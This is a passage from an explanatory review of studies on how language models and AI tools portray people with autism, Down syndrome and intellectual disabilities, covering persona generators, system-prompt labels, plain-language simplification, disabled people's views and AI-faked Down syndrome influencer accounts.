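In the studies above, the user or researcher decided who had the disability. *As an Autistic Person Myself* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2025) left that decision to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The researchers gave the model three names, an age range and a small virtual town, and it invented a job, personality and daily routine for each character. It then had to choose one of the three to be autistic, explain why and revise the description if necessary. The researchers ran 800 trials, 100 for each combination of two age ranges and four gender mixes, from three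 women to three men.

Park and colleagues report that the model chose men 72% of the time, close to the three-to-one ratio they cite for autistic people. This figure understates the model's preference for men, because in half of the trials all three characters had the same gender. In the other half, the model chose 376 men and 24 women, or 94% men. Men and women were equally common overall in these mixed groups, so random choices would have produced about 50% men.

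The paper's chi-square result of 14.362 matches a split in which the model made a woman autistic in 21 of the 200 groups with two women and one man, and in 3 of the 200 groups with one woman. In that split, the model still made the man autistic in about nine in ten groups with two women.

The autistic characters were on average about three years older than the others, although the researchers had also expected the model to choose younger ones. Many had technical jobs, such as software engineer. The model had already given more of these jobs to men, so the study can't separate the effect of the job from that of gender.

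Forcing a model to choose makes stereotyping more likely. Nothing in the town or the names indicated who was autistic, so the model could only choose at random or follow an association, and it clearly did the latter. But the result doesn't show how it would portray an autistic woman if a user asked for one.

Park and colleagues also analysed 200 of the explanations and revised descriptions. The autistic characters were often socially awkward and sensitive to noise or light, had a "unique perspective" and needed support. One could "still thrive" with "proper support and accommodations". The model also wrote enthusiastically about diversity, and in a few responses it described itself as autistic. It chose software engineers because their traits supposedly fitted autism, yet it also wrote that autistic people were underrepresented in the technology industry.

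The researchers call this combination a "bias paradox". They suggest that the training text mostly presents autism as a set of deficits, while later adjustments push the model to praise inclusion. This is plausible, but a study of outputs can't confirm it. Charity leaflets and school websites also mix praise with low expectations, so the model could have learned both from the same text.

### A group project with one autistic student

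*As an Autistic Person Myself* examined descriptions of one character at a time. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, a later paper by largely the same researchers, studied how characters get on with each other. GPT-4o mini played four college students who shared a dormitory and had one afternoon to finish an assignment together. In each run, one of the four was autistic and the others knew it. Each character was the autistic one in 30 of the 120 runs, and each run had about seven conversations.

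After every conversation, the model answered interview questions as each of the two characters who had taken part. Asked simply whether there had been difficulties, non-autistic characters reported them after 58% of conversations with an autistic partner and 43% of conversations with another non-autistic partner. Other questions mentioned autism directly:

| What the character reported | Non-autistic character, about an autistic partner | Autistic character, about a non-autistic partner |
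|---|---|---|
| Treated the partner differently for this reason | 77% | 39% |
| Had difficulties for this reason | 35% | 76% |

The model thus presented the non-autistic students as the ones who adapted and the autistic students as the ones who struggled. In its written explanations, too, non-autistic characters checked on their partner's progress and broke down complex ideas, and the autistic characters were grateful. In one answer, the model interpreted a table messy with papers and coffee cups as a sign that an autistic student might be unable to concentrate. The researchers contrast this with the "double empathy problem", an autistic researcher's theory that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other and share responsibility for the misunderstanding.

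The autistic characters hardly noticed the special treatment. They rated how well their partners treated them at 9.2 out of 10 and how differently they were treated at only 2.2, although the partners said they had treated them differently in most conversations. A real student might well find constant check-ins irritating.

The interview questions may have prompted some of these answers, since a model asked whether a partner's autism caused difficulties will readily name some. The simpler question is better evidence because it didn't mention autism, and the difference there was only 15 percentage points. Yet non-autistic characters blamed autism for difficulties after 35% of conversations. If the 43% is a fair baseline, they blamed autism for many problems that would have arisen with any partner.

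Like the story audit, the study had no comparison with another unusual trait. Its results come from the interviews, so they don't show whether the characters behaved differently during the conversations.

### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

All of these studies found that disability tended to dominate the portrayal of a character. Persona-L's characters kept mentioning their support, and the models' disabled social media users kept writing about advocacy and acceptance. GPT-3.5's autistic characters studied autism or represented neurodiversity, and the students' teamwork seemed to depend on whether the others made allowances. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because three of the studies used GPT-4o mini. It was the only model in the group project, the basis of Persona-L and one of the three models that wrote the social media posts. *As an Autistic Person Myself*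 used GPT-3.5, an older model from the same company.

The studies conflict over how much disabled characters struggle. Persona-L's characters seemed never to have a bad day, while GPT-3.5 suggested adding meltdowns to the lives of its autistic characters. The characters have different disabilities, which carry different stereotypes, but the task probably matters too. Models are usually upbeat when they introduce themselves as a disabled person but list problems when they have to explain how autism affects a character. In the group project, the same autistic characters gave their partners nearly perfect ratings but reported difficulties after three quarters of their conversations.

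The people who judged the outputs also wanted different things. Caregivers complained that personas with Down syndrome had no struggles. Park and colleagues treated frequent references to sensory problems as a bias, even though they cite a figure that 74% of autistic people have such sensitivities. If a developer added struggles to satisfy the caregivers, other reviewers could object that the new version focused on deficits.

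Both groups might accept a character who has difficulties and deals with them herself. "The shop gets too loud, so I wear headphones" and "My coworkers make sure I have my headphones, and I'm so grateful!" describe the same problem and solution, but she decides what to do about the noise only in the first version.

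## Default settings: menus, hidden instructions and unstated assumptions

A designer has to choose an age, a job and some abilities from menus before a Persona-L character with Down syndrome can answer a question. These menus can introduce a stereotype before the model generates any text. Hidden instructions and the model's assumptions can also introduce stereotypes, and they are harder to notice.

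### An age menu that stopped at 40

In the version of Persona-L that Wu and colleagues tested, no character could be older than 40. The developers set this limit because the published accounts that the tool retrieves came from people aged 10 to 40. Several participants took it to mean that the developers believed people with Down syndrome die young. One said that people with the condition are "living a lot longer nowadays".

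*Specific Susceptibility to COVID-19 in Adults with Down Syndrome* gives the average life expectancy of people with Down syndrome as 12 years in the 1940s and about 60 now. Better survival in childhood explains part of the change. *Changes in survival probabilities and mortality risks* reports that among children with Down syndrome born in Norway between 1967 and 2018, deaths before the age of five fell from a high of roughly 423 per 1,000 to a low of about 14.

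The menu therefore left out a large part of adult life. *Avoidable Mortality in Adults With Down Syndrome or With Other Intellectual Disabilities* covers 3,381 adults with Down syndrome who had died. Their median age at death was 59.5, compared with 81.9 in the general population of England and Wales, and three quarters had lived past 54. These figures don't predict how long today's young adults with Down syndrome will live, because they describe people born decades ago, when medical care was worse. They also exclude anyone who died in childhood.

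One of the participants who objected to the cap said that people with Down syndrome "can live into their forties, sometimes even fifties", which is also too low. If the developers had raised the cap to match her estimate, the menu would still have left out the last years of many people's lives.

The cap could affect a real product, depending on what the designer is working on. Sun and colleagues describe an imaginary junior designer, Jane, who has never known anyone with Down syndrome well and uses Persona-L to prepare for interviews. Jane is studying young professionals who are looking for jobs, so the cap would do her no harm. But if she were designing an app that reminds adults to take their medicine, she might create one persona from each of the tool's three age bands (teens, twenties and thirties). All three would probably have living parents, so she might have the app alert a parent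 whenever someone misses a dose.

That feature would be useless to a 58-year-old woman whose parents have died. She might also have dementia, which is very common in older people with Down syndrome. *Association of Alzheimer Disease With Life Expectancy in People With Down Syndrome* puts the average age at which Alzheimer's dementia begins in this group at 54.4, and average survival after that at 5.1 years. Jane could not have learned about either problem from any of her personas.

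The first steps in this chain are certain, because the data determined the menu and the menu ruled out older personas. The last step, from persona to product, is an example I invented. Nobody seems to have followed a real product from a Persona-L character to its release. Still, some designers could plausibly rely on personas alone. One designer Sun and colleagues interviewed pointed out that consulting real people takes more time because you have to make appointments. Another liked that she could get input easily instead of saying she had no time to make her product more inclusive.

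The cap also affected the developers' tests. Wu and colleagues used software to compare stereotypes in Persona-L's and GPT-4o's answers, but the characters they created were aged 19, 25 and 35, so the comparison couldn't detect stereotypes about older people with Down syndrome.

The developers had a reasonable motive for the cap. Without accounts from people over 40, the model would have had to invent more of what an older character said. Wu and colleagues liken restrictive menus to interfaces that manipulate users by limiting their options, but this comparison seems too harsh here because nobody chose the limit in order to mislead. A better solution would have been to offer older ages with a warning that the tool had no accounts from people of that age, so that designers wouldn't assume there were no such people.

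### Menus of jobs and strengths

Wu and colleagues report that participants found the list of jobs both too ambitious and too restrictive. Most of the remarks they quote about the list support only the first complaint. For example, the participant who thought few people with Down syndrome could work as waiters suggested a part-time role at a community centre instead.

The researchers' automated test used 12 occupations from Persona-L: artist, athlete, baker, business owner, cook, customer service worker, office assistant, school assistant, shop assistant, social activist, student and teacher. ("Waiter" isn't among them, so participants may have seen a slightly different list.) The variety avoids the stereotype that people with Down syndrome can do only the simplest jobs. But the list has no option for somebody who is unemployed, volunteers or attends a day program, although most adults in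 the National Core Indicators survey had no paid job in the community.

The omission matters even for Jane, whose personas are supposed to be looking for work. With the predefined options, she would have to make them students or already employed. Sun and colleagues also mention custom entries, so she could perhaps have typed "looking for a job", but only if she had noticed that the option was missing.

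The Key Abilities page, where designers choose their persona's strengths, drew more varied complaints. One participant agreed that memory was a strength of the people she knew, but disagreed about teamwork and willingness to learn. Another liked "persistent" and "creative", but added that some children persist by themselves and others need encouragement. A third felt that the tool didn't mention any struggles.

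The first two opinions would conflict only if the list were supposed to describe everyone with Down syndrome. If designers can give one persona a good memory and another a talent for teamwork, the list could increase variety, and it would work even better if some personas could have a poor memory.

The page did include difficulties, but the way they were presented may explain why one participant overlooked them. In the entry for memory, which Sun and colleagues reproduce, the persona says, "I have exceptional memory skills that greatly aid me in my work." The next sentence begins, "Despite the challenges posed by Down syndrome". The entry also lists complex information as something that makes remembering harder, and includes an example in which the persona feels overwhelmed by a new procedure until a supervisor breaks it into simpler steps.

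Any of these details could be true of a real person, but together they present the persona as someone who overcomes a disability and has their problems solved by a kind nondisabled person. The designer reads them before asking the persona any questions. If the later conversation seems full of gratitude and helpers, these details may be part of the cause, along with the model.

One participant suggested better choices, such as "conversations energize me" and "conversations deplete me". Neither is a strength or a weakness, and a designer has to think about which one suits the persona. Another participant said she couldn't tell from "Down syndrome" alone whether a persona had physical disabilities or trouble with speech. A speech setting might also have helped with the complaint that the personas talked like job applicants.

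All of this evidence comes from people's reactions to a single version of the tool, so it shows which options participants disliked but not whether different menus would have produced better personas.

### The same label in two places

Users can at least see a menu, unlike a system prompt. A chatbot may have several system prompts, because a company that builds a product can add its own to the model developer's. If a disability service sets up a chatbot for its clients and adds the line "The user has an intellectual disability," a client may never find out why the chatbot explains everything twice.

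*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters where such a label appears. The researchers used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since replaced, and labels for 50 groups, including religions, political views and health conditions. In one condition, they used the system prompt to tell the model that it was talking to a member of the group. In another, they began the user's message with "I am" and the label. For each label, the model then had to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups, so it described Buddhists to a socialist, to a deaf person and to everyone else on the list.

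A classifier scored how negative each description was. For each described group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score from the highest:

range = highest negative score for any audience − lowest negative score for any audience

They averaged the 50 ranges in each condition and compared the averages. Suppose descriptions of Buddhists score between 0.05 and 0.45 when the audience is in the system prompt, and between 0.05 and 0.15 when it is in the user's message. The ranges are 0.40 and 0.10, so the system prompt widens the range by 0.30. These are the real differences, averaged over all 50 groups:

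| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, −0.003 | GPT-4o, 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.197 |

In five of the six models, descriptions varied more with the audience when the label was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The larger model from each company also showed a bigger difference than the smaller one. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, but described them neutrally when the user's message contained the same information.

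A range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. If 49 audiences get almost identical descriptions and one audience gets a very hostile description, the range is as wide as if the descriptions varied a great deal. The most striking examples in the paper concern politics, so a few political audiences may account for much of the effect. A wider range also doesn't necessarily mean that descriptions became more negative on average, although the paper's chart for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests they did.

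#### Was the position really the cause?

The two conditions also differed in wording. The system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", but the version with the label in the user's message did not. A model that follows this instruction will describe centrists to a nationalist as a nationalist might. The instruction could easily account for much of the difference that Neumann and colleagues attribute to the label's position.

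Separating the two causes would require four conditions. The figures here are invented and show how often a chatbot might give a condescending answer to a user with an intellectual disability:

| Position of the label | Label alone | Label and "stay true to this identity" |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 10% | 25% |
| System prompt | 15% | 40% |

The experiment in effect compared the top left cell with the bottom right one, which differ by 30 percentage points. But moving the label without changing the wording makes a difference of only 5 points in the first column and 15 in the second.

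Even if the wording caused the whole effect, the result would still matter to anyone who writes system prompts, because a well-meaning company might write something like "Stay true to the nature of this identity" to personalise its product. When the identity is intellectual disability, that instruction is close to a request for a stereotype, because the model has no information about the user except the label.

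#### Results for intellectual disability

Intellectual disability was part of a category called "neurological and cognitive disability", which also included autism. Neumann and colleagues show this category's scores only as shades of colour in large charts, without separate figures. The averages in the table above are therefore the best available numbers, but they could be quite wrong for this group.

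A second version of the test, which replaced labels with hints about the user's tastes and habits, is even less informative about intellectual disability. The hints for this category described someone who likes media about neurodiversity, often advocates for it and values personalised learning. That description could fit an autistic campaigner or a special education teacher, but few readers would guess that the person had an intellectual disability.

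Two side observations may be more relevant. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a question about organ transplants in an imitation of Black American speech, beginning, "A'ight, so we talkin' 'bout organ transplants". When the label was in the user's message instead, it wrote in its normal style. Some models, especially the smaller ones, also wrote as though they belonged to the user's group, with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition". With an intellectual disability label, a model might similarly answer an adult in baby talk or write as though it had the disability. That is a guess, but a disability service could check for it in an afternoon before launching a chatbot.

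#### Changes in decisions

The label also affected decisions that had nothing to do with the user. Neumann and colleagues had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 situations, such as choosing who should receive an organ. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which for four cases without ties is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

In the example with the Black user, Gemini ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the label was in the system prompt and A, B, C, D when it was in the user's message. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

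In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, a label changed the rankings more when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. But the researchers describe the two changes as similar in size, and a larger change doesn't show which ranking is fairer. For users with an intellectual disability, it would be more useful to test whether the label changes the ranking of things they want, such as a flat, a job or a holiday.

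### Who does a model imagine when nobody specifies?

When a request doesn't mention disability, a model's response still depends on default assumptions about the person involved. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) tried to identify those assumptions. They used GPT-4o to help write 100 scenarios in which a character called Alex needs an answer from another called Blake. Five models played Blake: GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Each model answered first without labels and then with labels for both characters. The disability labels were "abled person", "physically disabled person" and "mentally disabled person".

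The researchers reasoned that if a label hardly changes the answer, the model was probably already imagining somebody like that. They turned each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers and subtracted the cosine of the labelled answer a and the unlabelled answer b from 1:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows. If each answer had only two numbers, a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) would give a · b = 24 and lengths of 5, so the distance would be 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Identical answers have a distance of 0.

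In all five models, the answers were closest to the unlabelled ones when Blake was "abled" and furthest when Blake was "mentally disabled". Blake's label generally mattered more than Alex's, which makes sense because the model was writing Blake's words.

The shifts were consistent but often small. In one scenario, Alex finds a small mistake in a graph the night before a presentation. Without labels, GPT-4o mini's answer is to fix it quickly and get some rest. When Blake is labelled "abled" and Alex "mentally disabled", the advice is the same in slightly different words, and the distance is 0.096. When Blake is labelled Muslim and Alex Christian, Blake suggests leaving the graph as it is, and the distance is 0.459. GPT-4o mini's average distance was 0.116 for disability labels and 0.096 for racial ones, so a typical disability label seems to have changed the phrasing more than the decision.

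#### Is a nondisabled default a bias?

As in the story audit, part of the effect may come from mentioning any unusual trait. "Mentally disabled person" gives a model many more topics to write about than "abled person", which offers very few, so it would probably change the answer more even if the model made no default assumption about the person.

Imagining a nondisabled person may also be reasonable in a single story, since by the RISP count fewer than one American adult in 100 has an intellectual or developmental disability. It becomes a problem when a model writes thousands of stories about shop assistants and never gives one a disability unless somebody asks. Disabled characters would then appear only when disability was the subject, which could help explain why their stories are so often about it. This remains a hypothesis, because Tan and Lee didn't count how often disabled characters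 appeared without a request.

#### Better answers from nondisabled helpers

A larger distance could mean that an answer is kinder, ruder or just different, so Tan and Lee had GPT-4o mini judge whether the labelled or the unlabelled answer was more helpful, honest and harmless. In four of the five models, labelled answers did worst when a "mentally disabled" Blake replied to an "abled" Alex. In three models, they did best when an "abled" Blake replied to a "mentally disabled" Alex.

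This looks a lot like the storyline in which disabled people receive good help but don't give it. However, the judge's input included the labels, and its instructions were to reward empathy and support. It may have favoured an answer because a nondisabled Blake was being extra gentle with a disabled Alex, which an audit of condescension should penalise. The human judges, who were student volunteers, agreed with it only moderately (an average kappa of 0.45).

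The study's biggest problem for this subject is its label, "mentally disabled", which many people would take to mean having a psychiatric illness. The researchers seem to have read it that way too, since they explain the weaker answers by citing work on the stigma of mental illness. In one scenario, Alex arrives at a clinic after a traumatic event and Blake is the therapist, and both are described as "mentally disabled". A model could write that scene without portraying intellectual disability at all. The study supports the idea that models treat nondisabled people as the norm, but it doesn't show how they respond to an intellectual disability label.

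### Memory, personality, length and reading level

Everyday chatbots also have defaults. Neumann and colleagues mention two ChatGPT features that can change its answers: a memory that keeps information from earlier conversations, and settings where users can describe their interests, values and preferences. No experiment seems to have tested how either feature affects users with intellectual disabilities, so the effects described here are inferences.

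With memory, a man who needs short sentences could ask for them once instead of in every conversation, which would help a great deal if he finds it hard to remember or phrase the request. But memory could also turn one remark into a permanent label. If he once mentioned his intellectual disability while asking about a benefits form, the chatbot might still simplify its answers when he asks about football, a subject he knows thoroughly. Something similar happened to the user whose bedtime reminders kept mentioning caregivers. Users who don't know about the memory can't correct it.

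A chatbot with a cheerful default personality may write "Great question!" to everybody. An accountant may find this mildly annoying, but to a woman who has heard "good girl!" from support workers all her life, it may sound like the same condescension. A paired-prompt audit would find no bias, because both users would get identical words.

Length and reading level probably matter most. If a chatbot normally answers a question about a new medicine in six paragraphs, a slow reader may give up before reaching the warning about alcohol. Asking for a shorter answer helps only users who know they can ask. Defaults matter more for people with intellectual disabilities than for most others, because the people who most need a different setting are often the least likely to find it. A relative or support worker could change the setting, but then someone else would be deciding how the chatbot talks to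 the user.

Many disabled users already describe their needs instead of a diagnosis, and this probably works best in hidden instructions too. "Use short sentences, explain one step at a time and keep all warnings" is safer than "The user has an intellectual disability", which may also lead the model to add praise, supervision and easier goals.

### Testing a default on its own

The evidence that defaults cause condescending portrayals is still weak. Persona-L's age menu did exclude older characters, but nobody measured its effect on designers. The system prompt experiment changed both the wording and the position, and the study of unlabelled characters inferred the default from distances between answers. Better experiments would change only the default.

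To test the effect of the age menu, researchers could ask designers to plan a medicine reminder for adults with Down syndrome, randomly giving each designer one of three versions of the same tool. In the first, the menu would stop at 40 without explanation. The second would have the same limit but explain that the tool lacked accounts from older people, though many people with Down syndrome live to about 60. In the third, the menu would go up to 80. All three would use the same model and accounts. Reviewers who didn't know which version each designer had used would then check whether the plan allowed for dementia or the death of a parent, and the designers would estimate how long people with Down syndrome live.

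If designers with the unexplained cap gave lower estimates than the other two groups, the cap would have misled them about life expectancy. If those with the explanation gave accurate estimates but still planned only for young users, the missing options would be the problem, and explaining the cap wouldn't be enough. The original interviews included only six designers, but the experiment would need about 62 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in the share of plans that allow for ageing.

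An experiment on answer length could isolate the effect of the default more cleanly. Adults with intellectual disabilities would ask a chatbot about everyday matters, such as a letter from the landlord. Half would get short answers with a "tell me more" button, and half would get long answers with a "make it shorter" button. Both groups could reach the same two texts, so any difference in understanding would come from which text appeared first. At the end, researchers would also ask each person which version they preferred. If most people in the second group preferred short answers but had never pressed the button, the company would have good reason to change its default, or at least to ask new users which they want.

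## What people with intellectual disabilities and their organisations say

Most of the judgments in the studies described so far came from relatives, professionals, people with other disabilities, or software. People with intellectual disabilities have also commented on AI, but often through organisations that had their own reasons for asking them.

### Four athletes respond to the story audit

When Special Olympics publicised its audit of 25,000 stories, it also published reactions from four of its athletes. Gabriel Davis, a youth ambassador from Pennsylvania, was "shocked and really disappointed". As an example of bias, he mentioned a search that presented people with intellectual disabilities as often needing help with "simple needs like dressing, cleaning, etc." He may have run this search himself or been describing the study.

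Renee Manfredi, an athlete leader from Hawaii, said, "Yes, I may need more support, but I am also more than that." She wondered whether AI systems lacked well-rounded information about people like her. Caitlin Baran, from Pennsylvania, feared that if AI treats people with intellectual disabilities differently, its users may do the same. Nyasha Derera, from Zimbabwe, said that many people have experienced exclusion but that there are also "powerful stories of inclusion", which could improve attitudes.

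Davis and Manfredi object to different things. Davis dislikes the claim that people with intellectual disabilities often need help with dressing, which is true of some people and false of many others. Manfredi accepts that she may need support but doesn't want to be portrayed only in terms of it. A story in which a sister helps Anna get dressed might satisfy Manfredi if Anna then went to work, argued with her boss about the rota and planned her own evening. Davis would probably still be annoyed if every story began that way.

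Derera's request is harder to meet than it looks, because a story about inclusion can easily turn into inspiration framing. Special Olympics introduces an article on its own website about Derera, who ran the Berlin Marathon, by saying he "has been beating the odds for his entire life". Finishing a marathon is an achievement for anyone, but a model trained on thousands of similar sentences may well use the same language when a man with an intellectual disability does something ordinary, such as buying milk.

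The four statements are weak evidence of what people with intellectual disabilities think in general. Special Olympics led the study, chose the spokespeople and published their words, and Baran works for it. All four speakers were reacting to the study's results, and none discussed a particular story, so they might have liked some of the stories the audit counted as paternalistic. Derera said in the Special Olympics press release that he had "not used AI extensively".

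### People who use chatbots

In 2023, Verma, Boland and Miesenberger surveyed 15 people with intellectual disabilities and four support staff about ChatGPT for *Bridging the Digital Divide for Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*. Participants generally found it easy to understand and useful for creating accessible content. They wanted visual aids, a way to speak instead of typing, and an Android app.

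None of these requests is about condescension. Perhaps ChatGPT's tone didn't bother anyone, or perhaps more basic problems, such as difficulty typing a question, came first. The favourable reaction also calls for some caution, because four of the 19 participants were staff. Many of the disability service's clients were probably also new to ChatGPT, since a manager there thanked the researchers for introducing them to it.

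Larger studies include very few people with intellectual disabilities. For *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups with 20 disabled people, only two of whom had an intellectual or developmental disability. Participants said that generative AI gave them more autonomy and helped them communicate. But they also had to spend money, give up personal data and take time to check its answers, and many kept using tools they distrusted because they needed them.

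In an earlier study by Gadiraju and colleagues, 56 people with various disabilities talked to a chatbot and discussed its replies in 19 focus groups. *Transforming Perceptions* (Hadar Souval, Haber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot repeatedly mentioned wheelchairs and portrayed disabled people often as passive, sad and lonely, and sometimes as inspiring. By contrast, caregivers who tested Persona-L complained that its characters with Down syndrome never had a bad day. The difference could be due to the disabilities, the tasks or the age of the models, but both groups expected a range of moods and saw only one.

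BJ Stasio, a self-advocate from New York, has typed by voice for years. His speech recognition software sometimes puts his words in the chat of an online meeting when he wants people to hear him, and it regularly changes his surname to "Starship". In Ervin and Golub's *Addressing Bias and Ableism*, he says he doesn't object to AI that lets him live as he wants, but he sees AI that doesn't do that as a waste of his time.

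### Should AI write plain language?

Many people with intellectual disabilities rely on plain language or "easy read" versions of documents, which use short sentences and explain difficult words. Chatbots can produce these versions in seconds, but disability organisations disagree about whether chatbots should.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an American organisation run by autistic people, firmly opposes using generative AI to make texts easier to read and has asked other organisations not to do so (ASAN, 2025). Its staff had asked an AI system to lower the reading level of a text about why autistic people deserve rights. The system added sentences about some autistic people having rare and amazing talents. ASAN objected that autistic people deserve rights with or without such talents.

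The staff asked only for easier words, but the AI introduced a stereotype by adding an argument that makes rights sound like a reward for being gifted. ASAN also argues that generative AI writes plain language as if for children because it associates a sixth-grade reading level only with children. If so, a request for simple words would be enough to cause some infantilization, even if the prompt didn't mention disability. ASAN doesn't name the models it tested or say how many texts it tried, so it's impossible to tell how often either problem occurred.

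ASAN also objects that AI will destroy jobs. Writing plain language is the only job some disabled people have, and the only kind some can do. Šveřepa and El Amrani, in *We want to understand the world we live in*, are less certain that these jobs will disappear. Both work for Inclusion Europe, which campaigns for people with intellectual disabilities and their families, and El Amrani is a self-advocate who has edited easy-to-read texts for more than 15 years. They expect AI to get better at this kind of writing. That could leave fewer jobs for editors with intellectual disabilities, or it could produce so many more texts that those editors have more to review.

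Šveřepa and El Amrani's complaints about existing easy-to-read texts are mostly about what people do. Some organisations put the easy-to-read logo on texts that are not easy to read. Others publish an easy version that announces a report without explaining what is in it, or release it so late that its readers have less time than everyone else to respond to a consultation. A chatbot could already fix the delay, but it could also make the first two problems much worse, because organisations that don't care whether their easy versions make sense can now produce many more of them.

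Rylin Rodgers, Microsoft's director of disability policy, argues for using AI in *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material*, pointing out that a printed leaflet can't answer questions. Someone reading about benefits could ask a chatbot what "means-tested" means, ask for an example, and then ask how it affects their own payments. Rodgers reports that disabled people want to ask such questions privately and at their own pace, but doesn't say how many said so. Microsoft sells Copilot, the chatbot the article recommends.

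ASAN and Rodgers disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different uses in mind. ASAN is mainly worried about organisations that publish AI text in place of work by disabled writers. Rodgers is mainly interested in readers who ask AI their own questions, and agrees that people must review AI drafts before publication. If a council can pay a good editor, an AI version is a poor substitute. But landlords hardly ever pay an editor to simplify a letter about the rent, so a chatbot's explanation may be the only one a tenant can get.

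If the tenant needs the chatbot because the letter is too hard to read, he can't easily check the chatbot's explanation against the letter.

#### What professional editors found

Kumar, Glazko and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Readability Metrics*, interviewed 11 people who produce plain language at three American disability organisations, including one with an intellectual or developmental disability. Five of them also reviewed GPT-4o's simplified versions of 12 documents. They found these problems:

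| Problem | Documents affected |
|---|---|
| Technical terms without definitions | 11 of 12 |
| Changes in meaning | 5 of 12 |
| Structure that didn't suit the organisation's readers | 4 of 12 |
| Missing information | 3 of 12 |

In one document, GPT-4o replaced a legal definition of a type of murder with a statement that the law "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more". The new sentence is easier to read, but it describes different crimes. The editors counted 54 technical terms that needed explaining across the 12 documents, and GPT-4o had defined none of them.

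Ordinary readability scores can't detect either mistake. The most common one, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "You can ask the state for an HCBS waiver" has 9 words and 13 syllables, so its reading grade is 3.5 + 17.0 − 15.6, or about 5. That score is excellent, but the sentence is useless to anyone who doesn't know that an HCBS waiver is a Medicaid arrangement that pays for support at home. Adding that explanation would help the reader but make the score worse.

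The organisations' own plain-language documents averaged a grade 10.2 reading level, well above the third to eighth grade that guidelines recommend. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the guidelines miss qualities that matter to readers, such as definitions and completeness. They may be right, but the study didn't test readers with intellectual disabilities, and a text at grade 10 may be too hard for many of them. The editors may also have preferred their own conventions, since they were reviewing AI versions of documents that their organisations had already simplified. One of the three organisations had tried AI for policy documents and stopped because checking the output took too much work.

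### Access, privacy and protection

Other organisations focus more on whether people can get technology at all. AAIDD's *Technology and Internet Access*, a position statement adopted in May 2026, calls for affordable devices, internet access that is treated like electricity and water, and money for training and repairs. It doesn't mention AI. The statement is a useful corrective to a debate about tone, because most people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in the United States have incomes below the poverty line, and people who can't afford a phone can't benefit from a respectful chatbot.

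Special Olympics also wants more AI. It hopes that AI will simplify medical records, give directions and help people make decisions, and it asks developers to involve people with intellectual disabilities from the start. Special Olympics is working with Microsoft, according to Disability Scoop.

*AI Companions*, from Pennsylvania's Office of Developmental Programs, is far more cautious. It warns that people with intellectual disabilities and autism may trust a companion chatbot too much, miss its mistakes, become dependent on it or lose interest in other people. These concerns are reasonable, particularly because companion chatbots tend to agree with their users. The guidance is supposedly for people with intellectual disabilities as well as their carers, but nearly all of its advice is for carers, who are advised to use the chatbot with the person and teach them to set time limits.

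This advice conflicts with the privacy that Rodgers describes. A woman who wants to know about contraception, or whether her support worker is allowed to read her post, may be asking a chatbot because she doesn't want the worker there. As a compromise, a carer could teach her how to check an answer and then let her do it alone. Guidance written for her could also explain the risks directly. The European Disability Forum's *The risks of Artificial Intelligence for people with disabilities* (2024) tries to do this for disabled people in general, using short lines and easy words.

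### Invented people with Down syndrome

In 2025, 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* described a network of Instagram accounts that stole videos from real creators and used AI to alter their faces so they appeared to have Down syndrome. The accounts sent viewers to sites that sold sexual content.

CBS News' *Why people are using AI to fake disabilities like Down syndrome online* identified more than 30 accounts doing this on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Only a few disclosed that they used AI. One account had more than 130,000 followers and promoted an adult site. The account's owner told CBS, "Yeah, I make good money from it." Another account claimed to raise money for the National Down Syndrome Society, which had never heard of the fundraiser.

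Alex Bolden, who has Down syndrome and works for the society, had spent years building 24,000 followers. Some of the impostors reached that number in a few months. "It's not right to steal our stories just to get attention online," Bolden told CBS.

The society's president, Kandi Pickard, said that only people with Down syndrome should speak about what it's like to have it. Taken literally, her principle would also rule out Persona-L, whose characters describe life with Down syndrome in the first person. Designers who use Persona-L know that its characters are artificial, but they may still consult them instead of people with Down syndrome.

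British charities condemned similar images in March 2026. eNCA's *AI used to make 'fetishised' images of disabled women* reports that one TikTok video of a dancing woman had four million views. The Down's Syndrome Association called the trend a scam that could hurt people with the condition, and the head of Disability Rights UK compared it to historical freak shows.

These accounts present women with Down syndrome as sexual, the opposite of eternal children, so an audit that checked only for infantilization might give the accounts a good score. One caption read, "A girl with Down syndrome can also go clubbing to flirt!" A real woman with Down syndrome could post the same words to insist that she is an adult, but here somebody else attributed them to an invented woman to make money.

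#### Sellers who don't exist

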